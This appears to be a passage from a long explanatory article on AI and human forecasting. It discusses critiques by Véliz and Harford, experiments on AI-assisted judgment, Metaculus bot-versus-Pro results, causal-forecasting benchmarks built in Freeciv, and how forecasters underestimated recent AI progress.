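Véliz goes further than Harford. According to the publisher's summary in the ECU library catalog, she argues that predictions about people tend to be self-fulfilling and that the main promise of prediction is power over others. The Kirkus review of *Prophecy* quotes her as saying that predictions are often "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge".

Loan approvals, one of the examples in Publishers Weekly's *Prophecy*, show how a prediction can help make itself come true. Suppose a lender's software rates a shopkeeper as likely to default, so the lender charges 18% interest on a $50,000 loan instead of 8%. The shopkeeper must then pay an extra $5,000 a year, which makes a default more likely. If the lender refuses the loan, nobody learns whether the shopkeeper would have repaid it, so nobody can score the prediction.

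Predicting what individuals will do also takes a lot of data about them. Ethics Unwrapped, a website at the University of Texas, quotes Véliz calling surveillance and prediction "partners in crime in the struggle for power".

One of her remedies is disbelief. As america2.news' *The Power of Predictions with Carissa Véliz* summarizes it, self-fulfilling prophecies work only if we believe them, so people shouldn't obey in advance. In the bank run example, the bank would probably survive if its depositors ignored the forecast. But the shopkeeper's disbelief wouldn't help, because only the lender has to believe the software.

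The same summary describes prediction markets as "engines of influence" and mentions anonymous accounts that received funds hours before an attack on Iran and then made $1.2 million. That looks more like inside information than influence, since someone who knew about the attack could have profited without the market affecting it.

According to the publisher's summary, Véliz also thinks a free society needs better preparation, not more prediction. Some preparations, such as a reserve of fuel or cash, are useful in many emergencies and don't require precise probabilities. But no government can prepare for everything, and deciding what to leave out requires some sense of what is likely.

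Véliz's argument is strongest for predictions about individuals, which a bank or employer can act on at once. It applies less to the questions in the Cup or ForecastBench. Harford's example is whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire. A published probability is unlikely to affect the outcome much compared with the progress of the war and the interests of the governments involved.

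### One adviser for everybody

Ownership of the systems would matter less if people could choose among many that made different mistakes. Even with many bots, that choice may be limited, since most of the successful developers in Metaculus' spring survey used OpenAI's models.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

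The correlation is less alarming than it sounds, because it comes partly from measuring all the models against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who know nothing and independently pick probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, will usually both be far too low when an event happens and far too high when it doesn't. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86. Spiro's better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of a Yes on average, by between 7 and 14 percentage points.

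Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced people, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth. After accounting for that, Spiro found no significant effect. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from just before the launch with forecasts from about three months later, when few people can have been relying on AI. It therefore doesn't tell us much about what happens when everyone has an AI adviser.

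### What people gain from making forecasts

Harford's other argument is about the forecaster. He compares delegating a forecast to having a language model write an essay. However good the essay is, the person who typed the prompt has missed the experience of thinking it through over several drafts.

A student who has AI write an essay on the causes of the First World War loses mainly the learning, because nobody needs the essay itself. A finance minister does need an inflation forecast, and might reasonably accept learning less to get a more accurate one. The comparison with students fits the minister's junior analysts better, since they are still learning to make these judgments.

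Harford also mentions scenario planning, in which a group works out several ways the future might go and what each would require. He thinks a good exercise is valuable partly because experts and decision makers think through these possibilities together. In *Why good forecasters become better people*, Harford (2018) writes from his own experience that on a contentious issue, it can feel safer to discuss possible futures than to argue about the present.

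Participants in scenario planning benefit from talking to each other, and an AI can't do that for them even if it writes the scenarios. Harford calls scenario planning "a very different type of futurology" from a tournament. Someone who forecasts for the Cup by entering probabilities alone on a website gets little of that benefit.

People also lose the benefit only if they would otherwise have made forecasts, and few make formal ones. *Superforecasting* sold widely, yet only about fifty participants per Cup, including bots, answer most of the questions. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes a trial among public health staff in England in which 17 people took part in the first tournament and nine in the second. Most of them forecast better than someone with no information would have, so the exercise wasn't beyond them. People lose little practice if an AI forecast replaces a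 hunch that nobody wrote down.

### Does forecasting make people less partisan?

Harford cites a study by Mellers, Tetlock and the psychologist Hal Arkes as evidence that forecasting improves people. Mellers had earlier said in *Scientists show prediction polls can outdo prediction markets* (2017) that the researchers were looking for ways "to pry open closed minds".

According to Harford's 2018 column, researchers recruited people for a forecasting tournament and randomly assigned some of them to a control group that made no forecasts. One question was whether President Trump would announce, within 100 days of taking office, that the US would leave the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. The participants reported their own political attitudes and estimated the other side's.

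According to the summary on Good Judgment's website, the study drew on a two-year forecasting tournament about events in the US. People who "actively engaged" in it had more moderate policy preferences than those who made no forecasts, and they attributed more moderate views to their opponents. Neither Harford nor the summary gives how many people took part or how large the differences were.

The words "actively engaged" may also mean that the comparison left out people who stopped forecasting. Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, but they may not stay alike if people drop out of one of them. Suppose each group has 100 people, 40 of them strongly partisan. Half the partisans assigned to forecast get bored or annoyed and stop, while everyone else continues. Only 20 of the remaining 80 forecasters, or 25%, are strongly partisan, compared with 40% of the control group, though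 nobody has changed their mind. Comparing everyone assigned to each group would avoid this problem.

If the effect is real, one possible explanation is Harford's suggestion that good forecasting requires an open mind, the ability to see the world through other people's eyes and a readiness to admit mistakes. The abstract of *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization*, reproduced on Marginal Revolution in 2018, similarly groups tournaments with other exercises that make people humbler about what they know, such as asking them to explain in detail how a policy works. A later research project, described by the John Templeton Foundation, set out to identify which part of a tournament has the effect. The candidates included being accountable for forecasts, getting feedback on them and hearing opponents' views.

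The evidence on hearing other views is discouraging. *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments* (Chen, 2023), a thesis that Tetlock supervised, used data from 518 members of the public. They made forecasts about climate, the economy and war, then read forecasts and reasons that supposedly came from teammates. Some saw a narrow range of views and others a wide one. The wide range didn't make their forecasts more accurate, and it left them feeling less warmly towards conservatives than those who saw the narrow range. But the session took at most about 90 minutes and everyone made forecasts, so the result doesn't contradict the original finding.

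*Predicting progress* reports that in a three-year tournament with 520 people, those who recognized the limits of their knowledge forecast more accurately. That fits Harford's description of good forecasters, but it may not mean that forecasting makes people humble.

Alternatively, tournaments may change how people answer surveys more than what they believe. In *Do you really believe that?*, about 15% of Republicans vehemently rejected the statement that temperatures had risen over the past century. When the researchers paid participants for accurate estimates, no such extreme group appeared. A tournament may get people into the habit of answering as if accuracy mattered, even on a questionnaire about their politics. That could still be good for public debate, but it is a smaller change than a new outlook.

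*Intellectual humility and probabilistic belief* offers modest support for the idea that people are humbler about beliefs they put a probability on. People were humbler about the political and moral beliefs they held as probabilities than about those they held as certainties. But people who thought more in probabilities were not humbler in general. If forecasting works the same way, its benefits may be limited to the subjects someone forecasts.

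The polarization study is a reason to try tournaments in schools or government departments, but it is weak evidence that society would lose much by letting AI forecast. Harford was more cautious in his 2018 column than in the new one, pointing out that centrism isn't always a virtue and that the treatment takes months.

### Reasons and alternatives

In the Arabic translation published by the newspaper Al Bayan, Harford ends by saying that good-faith forecasting makes us better people, so we should think carefully before handing it over entirely to machines. He doesn't want to ban AI forecasts, and his caution about handing forecasting over "entirely" still allows plenty of AI use, including some of what his critics propose.

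De Neufville doubts that the traditional forecasting product, a single probability, was ever much use to decision makers. It suits researchers who study accuracy, but someone who has to act also needs to know why an event is likely, what would make it more or less likely, and how the main alternatives compare. Assembling a panel of people to answer these questions is usually too slow and expensive. De Neufville thinks AI could make such forecasts available to everyone, which would also benefit Preseen's business.

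Forecasting with AI does save money. According to Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's $8 forecast of 7% for the fall in respiratory infections was close to the 8.8% from Preseen's system and the 5% to 10% from a human superforecaster. Nobody will know until 2040 whether any of them was right. At $8 each, forecasts for a hundred variations on a question would cost $800.

AI can easily produce both probabilities and reasons, but the reasons are harder to assess. Harford notes that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, which is why Tetlock scored predictions and not explanations. An AI can give three pages of persuasive reasons that had little to do with how it reached its forecast. Decision makers would need to check some of those reasons themselves, which takes the kind of skill Harford fears they would lose.

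Good Judgment favours "Superforecasters plus AI". Hatch says people should stay involved because machines are "backward looking by definition". People also learn from the past, so that can't be the whole difference, but the combination is worth testing.

### Forecasting with AI help

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult. They instructed some participants' AI assistants to follow superforecasters' methods, and others' to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. A control group had a weaker model that didn't give numerical forecasts.

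The good and the bad assistant both improved accuracy by between 24% and 28% over the control group. One question produced extreme results, and without it the improvement was 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the bad one.

Oddly, a deliberately poor adviser helped people a lot. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment doesn't establish why they improved. They may have copied the adviser's number, which was still better than their own, or the conversation may have made them think harder. Harford would have less to worry about in the second case, since people would still be thinking about the forecast themselves.

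People combine an AI's forecast with their own rather than just copying it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants made a forecast and then saw recommendations from two AI systems. Their final forecasts gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first estimate, 0.37 to one system and 0.28 to the other. Someone who began at 40 and saw recommendations of 70 and 60 would finish at about 57. This weighting is sensible if the two systems are independent, but if they share a mistake, that mistake gets almost two-thirds of the weight.

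People are also poor at telling which advice to take. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using AI across ten datasets, including medical diagnosis, fake videos and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested. In one, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the other, a person and the AI judged the case separately, and a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer settled any disagreement.

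The separate judgments were more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. When the AI was right and disagreed with someone's first judgment, people who received its answer as advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while a second person working independently agreed with it 71% of the time. Advice worked better when the AI was wrong. Advised people kept their correct answer in 80% of such disagreements, while the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47%. But the AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains from independent judgment outweighed the losses.

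None of those ten datasets concerned world events, but Berger, Analytis and colleagues had tested the same procedure on six others, including two from geopolitical forecasting, in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026). Across the six, it was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. Their analysis suggests that combining people and AI helps most when the two are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. The best human forecasters are now roughly as accurate as AI, but people will have less to add as AI improves.

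A better forecast may not lead to a better result. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) mentions a study of a bakery that used AI to predict the next day's sales. The bakery's forecasts became more accurate and it threw away less, but it also sold less, possibly because it baked too little on busy days.

Loss of skill matters most to Harford's argument, but these experiments provide little evidence about it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues warn that advice from AI may weaken people's own ability to decide, but they didn't measure this. Schoenegger and colleagues didn't take the assistant away to see how people managed alone. To measure any loss of skill, researchers would have to give AI to a random half of a group of forecasters for several months and then test everyone without it.

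### A ministry plans for a fuel shortage

In an invented example, an energy ministry fears a fuel shortage this winter that would cost the country $200 million. The ministry asks an AI system how likely a shortage is, and then how likely it would be under each of the ministry's options.

| Option | Cost of the option | Chance of a shortage | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 30% | $60 million |
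| Ask companies to save fuel | $5 million | 24% | $53 million |
| Buy extra fuel now | $30 million | 10% | $50 million |
| Do both | $35 million | 8% | $51 million |

The minister can use the comparison to decide what to do, as de Neufville says, but not the original forecast of 30% alone. The AI can produce the comparison in an afternoon and update it every morning. But the comparison relies on "what if" forecasts, which are harder than most questions in the Cup. If the true chance of a shortage after buying fuel were 15%, the expected cost of buying would be $60 million, no better than doing nothing.

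An official at the port might know why 15% is closer. Perhaps one of the two unloading berths is out of use, and this isn't in any public document. The official would probably mention it in a planning meeting when someone proposed buying more fuel, but a minister who only received the table would never hear about it. At the meeting, the transport and health departments could also discover that both were counting on the same emergency reserve. People who had argued through the options would be better prepared to improvise if something happened that was not in the table.

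The ministry would have to be careful about who saw the forecast. If two million drivers heard about it and each bought an extra 20 litres, they would take 40 million litres out of the supply within days and might cause the shortage themselves. The AI company would also learn from the ministry's questions what the government was worried about. That information would be valuable to anyone trading in fuel, and some forecasting companies also trade. The ministry would need a contract that stopped the company from trading on the information or selling it, or a system it ran itself.

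The ministry could keep much of the benefit of both approaches by having officials write down their own probabilities before they see the AI's. This would take a few hours and would give the ministry a record of who forecasts well. If the officials' forecast was 15% and the AI's was 30%, they could start by looking for the reasons for the gap. The officials might have missed a refinery's maintenance schedule, or the AI's forecast might not have accounted for a tanker already on its way.

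## Tests after the headlines: professionals against bots, and harder kinds of question

An official who disagrees with an AI's forecast needs to know how accurate both usually are. The Cup and ForecastBench are imperfect guides, because the Cup rewards constant updating and ForecastBench compares today's AI with human forecasts from 2024. Metaculus' FutureEval comes closer to a fair contest by putting the same questions to bots and Pro Forecasters within the same three days.

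### The same questions for bots and Pros

In the spring 2026 edition, which ran from January 7 to April 15, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. Metaculus also gave about a third of the questions, picked more or less at random, to ten Pros, so the two groups could be compared on 99 questions.

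The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots had the last hour and a half of that period. Neither side could see the other's forecasts, but the Pros could see one another's and discuss them in the comments.

Metaculus then compared the ten Pros, as a team, with a team of ten bots. It chose the bots by their scores on the questions the Pros didn't answer. Choosing the ten best bots on the 99 shared questions would have included some that were just lucky on those questions, which would have made the bot team look better than it was.

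The table shows the bot team's average head-to-head score in each tournament that included Pros. A negative score means the Pros did better. The last column converts the score into the probability the bot team would have given to what happened if the Pros had given it 80%.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' equivalent if the Pros said 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71.5% |
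| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 73.2% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67.0% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 79.8% |

The bots made no visible progress against the Pros in the first year. Metaculus notes that the bots' true score could have been −15 in all four tournaments, with luck explaining the differences between their results. The gap almost closed in the spring of 2026, as *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported on September 2, two weeks before *The Economist*'s article on the Cup.

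The summer results followed on December 1. Wilson found the Pros ahead by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily have produced (p = 0.935).

### Why this isn't a tie

As with the ForecastBench results, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two sides are equal, and Metaculus warns that the result "should not be confused with a tie". The spring confidence interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere in that range. At the lower end, the bots would forecast 76% when the Pros forecast 80%, and at the upper end they would forecast 82%. The Pros could therefore have a real advantage that 99 questions were too few to detect.

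The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score and has a higher p-value, but it is not stronger evidence of equality because the estimate is less precise. The summer interval in the table, about −6.6 to 6.1, is calculated from the p-value and is nearly twice as wide as the spring interval. The change of one point since spring is not statistically significant (Wilson gives it a p-value of 0.784).

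Metaculus would need about 1,270 shared questions to measure the gap to within one point either way, if scores varied as much as they did in spring. With 99 shared questions per tournament and three tournaments a year, that would take more than four years.

The bots almost certainly gained on the Pros between Q2 2025 and spring 2026. The gap narrowed from −20 to about −1, and the intervals for the two periods don't come close to overlapping.

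The Pros look better by number of questions won. In spring they outscored the bots on 64% of the questions. If each side had an even chance on every question, the Pros would do at least that well only about one time in 200. The average scores were still close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Greater confidence can produce this pattern. If the Pros forecast 95% and the bots 90%, the Pros gain about 5 points when the event happens and lose 69 when it doesn't. The Pros would win most such questions even if 90% were exactly right. Counting wins favors the more confident side, so the average score is the better guide to accuracy.

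The bots' results also varied with the type of question. In spring they trailed by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.0 on multiple choice, but led by 3.5 on questions that required a number. Metaculus puts little trust in these figures because the samples are small. Some developers had also found that when the answer had to be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, a bot could put all its probability on whole numbers, which a person drawing a curve on the website couldn't do. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem.

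### Single forecasters and crowds of bots

When Metaculus ranked everyone individually on the shared questions in spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In summer the Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, according to Wilson. These rankings seem hard to reconcile with the two teams being nearly equal.

One probable reason is that the Pros could read each other's forecasts. A Pro who had missed an important fact could learn it from a colleague and revise their forecast, so each Pro's score already included some of the benefit of working as a team. The bots worked separately and got that benefit only when Metaculus took their median. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

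The ranking also adds up points, which penalizes missed questions. Answering every question is usually easier for software than for people, but nearly all the Pros answered at least 97 of the 99. One of Preseen's two bots answered 71 and came 15th, although its average of 23.2 points was higher than that of six Pros. Its average might have fallen if it had answered the rest, but some of the Pros' lead in this ranking came from answering more questions.

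Adding bots to a team helps only up to a point. The spring team's accuracy began to decline after about ten members, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In the table's terms, that is like forecasting 71% when the Pros forecast 80%. The Pros were chosen for their records, so it's fairer to compare them with the best bots than with all of them. But a customer who picks a bot without checking its record probably won't get one as accurate as a Pro.

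### How a bot can win the Cup while the Pros stay ahead

The summer Cup and FutureEval have different entrants, questions and scoring, so a bot could lead the Cup in August while the Pros held a slight lead in FutureEval.

FutureEval pays its ten Pros to answer every question, while the Cup relies on people who choose to spend a season on it. Cup scores also cover the whole time a question is open, which may be months, while FutureEval scores only the last forecast made before a question closes after three days.

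Suppose a yes-or-no question stays open for 60 days and resolves Yes. The other entrants all say 60%. A bot says 70% on the first day and never changes its forecast, while a person first forecasts on day 31, giving 80%. In the Cup, the bot narrowly wins with about 15 points to the person's 14, because the person earns 29 points for only half the period. Under FutureEval's scoring, the same forecasts would put the bot 13 points behind.

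Individual bots' rankings also vary a lot between contests. Laertes, which led the Cup on August 20, was on the spring FutureEval team because it had done well on the bots-only questions, but it wasn't among the top 20 individuals on the 99 questions shared with the Pros. Mantic's bot, a regular in the Cup's top ten, came 19th on those shared questions.

FutureEval is the better test of judgment on a given day, and it gives no sign that bots have overtaken professionals. It does support the view that a team of the best bots is now close to a team of Pros. Alexander claimed in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top humans. "Equal" is reasonable, but these results don't support "beat".

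### Conditional questions

Everything discussed so far concerns what Alexander calls traditional questions, such as whether the Democrats will win the next election. Alexander's essay is mostly about how quickly AI's success will fade on other kinds. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), which tested ordinary language models on events after their training data ended, had already found that their forecasting ability varied greatly with what the researchers asked and how they asked it.

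A conditional question asks how likely something is if something else happens first, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win, or what will happen to crime if a city cuts its police budget. These questions are closer to the decisions that governments and voters have to make.

Prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional forecasts. A market has to refund every bet if the condition isn't met, and Alexander adds that sports betting attracts more customers. An AI forecaster has neither problem, and FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts.

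Nobody has shown that AI forecasts on conditional questions are as good as those on ordinary ones. Alexander writes that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found the AI systems of the time significantly worse on conditional questions. They didn't seem to fully understand what the condition meant. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, though they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. The institute is preparing a larger test.

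Scoring is slow for the same reason that markets struggle. If each condition has a 20% chance of being met, a researcher needs about 500 conditional questions to get 100 that can be scored.

### From conditional to causal

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the question a voter cares about. Alexander's example is whether electing Democrats in 2026 would harm the economy in 2027. A bad economy before the election would help the Democrats win, because voters would blame the Republican president. If the economy then stayed bad, Democratic victories would tend to be followed by bad economies, even if the victories did no harm.

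In the invented figures below, the winning party has no effect on the economy at all.

| | Bad economy in 2026 (40% chance) | Good economy in 2026 (60% chance) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Democrats win | 80% | 40% | 56% |
| Chance of a bad 2027 if Democrats win | 70% | 20% | 49% |
| Chance of a bad 2027 if Republicans win | 70% | 20% | 29% |

The correct conditional forecasts are 49% if the Democrats win and 29% if the Republicans win. A newspaper would be wrong to report that a Democratic win raises the risk by 20 percentage points, because most Democratic wins in this example come after a bad year and most Republican wins come after a good one.

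To get a causal forecast, you compare the parties within each column and then weight the columns by how likely they are:

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

The answer is 40% for both parties, so the apparent harm disappears.

A real forecast would also have to allow for other factors, such as whether the country was at war. Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, so ten variables produce 1,024. Alexander says it would be crazy to ask people for that many forecasts but that an AI could do them. FutureSearch's system charged $8 for his test question, and at that price 1,024 forecasts would cost about $8,200. At least one company already tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works.

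Including more variables doesn't guarantee the right answer. The comparison will still mislead if the forecaster leaves out something that affects both the election and the economy. Including too many variables can also mislead. If the winning party raised taxes in 2027 and this damaged the economy, a forecaster who held tax rates constant would remove the harm they were trying to measure. Someone has to know which variables come before the election and which follow from it.

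A ministry thinking of buying fuel faces the same problem. Governments tend to buy extra when a shortage already looks likely, so an AI that relied on past cases might find that purchases and shortages tend to occur together and advise against buying.

### Testing causal forecasts in a strategy game

Nobody can observe the results of both a Democratic and a Republican win in the same election. The Forecasting Research Institute's solution is Freeciv, a free computer game modelled on *Civilization*, in which several countries build cities, trade and fight. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play both versions.

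In June, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) described a first version in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They stop a game between computer-controlled countries at turn 60 and give the forecaster a report of about 300 lines, with maps. The forecaster answers questions such as how many cities a country will have at turn 240, and they then let the game continue to find out. For causal questions, they copy the saved game and make a change before continuing. In pilot studies, they switched a country's government to a republic or gave the country 500 gold.

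As a check on whether AI systems simply misunderstand conditions, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a dummy condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.165, against 0.169 without the condition, so the conditional wording alone didn't make its forecasts worse. However, the pilots were demonstrations and too small to measure causal skill properly.

In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (October 2026) tested eleven language models in 475 Freeciv worlds with changes to things like a country's money, research or attitude to a neighbour. They replayed each saved game without a change, with a real change and with a placebo, a change that should make little or no difference. The unchanged replay is the baseline, and the placebo shows whether a model reacts merely to being told that something has changed.

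They scored the predicted effects with a measure they call capture:

capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the actual effects)

Capture is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one who always predicts no effect. Suppose a change adds 100 gold to a country's treasury by a later turn, and the model predicts 250. The direction is right, but the error is 150, so capture is 1 − 150/100 = −0.5, which is worse than predicting no effect.

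Most models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but nine of the eleven had a capture score below −0.3 in the main setting. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. Among predictions that got the direction right, between 17% and 35% were more than twice as large as the real effect. Models also tended to move their forecasts about as much for a placebo as for a real change.

Skill at ordinary forecasts didn't reliably carry over to predicting effects. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven at predicting quantities such as a country's future wealth, but among the weaker ones at predicting the direction of effects. This is the kind of decay Alexander asks about. A company director choosing between two plans would be unwise to trust an AI's estimate of the difference between them just because the AI does well in the Cup.

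This weakness may be fixable. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol extra tools and a manual of Freeciv's rules and regular patterns, drawn from other game worlds. Its capture score rose from −0.60 to +0.13, and its reaction to placebos fell to about 14% of its reaction to real changes. Because luck affects each replay, the highest score anyone could expect was about +0.39. Specialized forecasting bots, which already add tools and instructions to a model, might therefore do better than the eleven models did on their own, although nobody has a comparable manual for the world economy.

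Li and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts were useful by having different models advise an AI player and then trying out the player's plans. Advice from Opus 5 and Sol seemed to improve the player's score by 1.3 to 1.4 points compared with having it review its own plan. Advice from Kimi K3 seemed to lower the score slightly, although Kimi K3 was better than either at ordinary forecasts. In one game, the player had mistaken a conditional probability of a loss for a certainty. Opus 5 corrected the mistake and had the player spend the remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities.

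The game is a limited stand-in for politics because its computer-controlled countries follow fixed rules. Lee and colleagues warn that skill in the game may not transfer to worlds with human opponents who adapt. Alexander accepts that real events are harder to predict than Freeciv, but sees no obvious reason why the *gap* between ordinary and causal forecasts should be different in the real world. One possible reason is that people look for ways around policies and rule-based opponents don't, which would make real causal questions harder than the game suggests.

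Shocks cause trouble in the game as well. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion study, argues that more capable models can make worse forecasts when it matters most, because they are too sure that a steady trend will continue. Lee and colleagues cite one of its results, on forecasts of a country's treasury. Each of the model's forecasts included a level that the treasury should have ended up below only 10% of the time. In forecasts made 180 to 210 turns ahead, it ended up below that level about half the time.

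### Forecasts of AI progress

People forecasting AI progress have made nearly the opposite mistake by doubting that a trend would continue. Alexander calls AI an anomaly because both people and AI systems that forecast well on other subjects have underestimated it year after year. Early in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, a set of seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI proof that solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

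The forecasters had some basis for the 5%. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 26 years since the prizes began, or about 4% a year, so 5% was already above the historical rate. The Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers to start from how often something has happened before, but this works badly when the solver has changed greatly since most of those years.

One surprise doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, but the longer record is more damaging. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

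| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
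| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most on the two tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. He gave the Millennium problem only a 7% chance of being solved by the end of 2027. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but Todd found that you would have done well to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

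The five misses are related, because if AI improves faster than expected in general, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low. The record is therefore better evidence of one large error about the pace of progress than of a general inability to forecast AI. Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a special problem.

Todd gives two reasons for the error. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. On a steady exponential trend, the same amount of progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% would raise it from 10% to 20%, but the natural guess is that it would add another two points and bring it to 12%.

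Ordinary forecasting habits probably made this worse. In FutureEval's spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions ended in No, and Metaculus instructs its simple bots to lean towards the status quo. That advice works well for a question about whether a government will fall by March, but poorly for one about a technology that has been improving quickly for years.

The forecast was too cautious about AI's abilities, but Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on national income and employment by now. A forecaster can therefore greatly underestimate how fast AI's abilities will grow and still predict its economic effects accurately, at least over a year or two.

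Some people foresaw the technical progress. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits them with taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario in which chatbots develop into models that write notes to themselves and then into agents. Most of its technical predictions held up, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones didn't.

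Nardo thinks the future of AI will now depend more on politics and economics, where extrapolating a trend is often impossible or gives the wrong answer. Superforecasters and the best bots have good records on political questions, but mostly on those that resolve within months. A government that wants to know how it will regulate AI in 2031 can't rely on either record.
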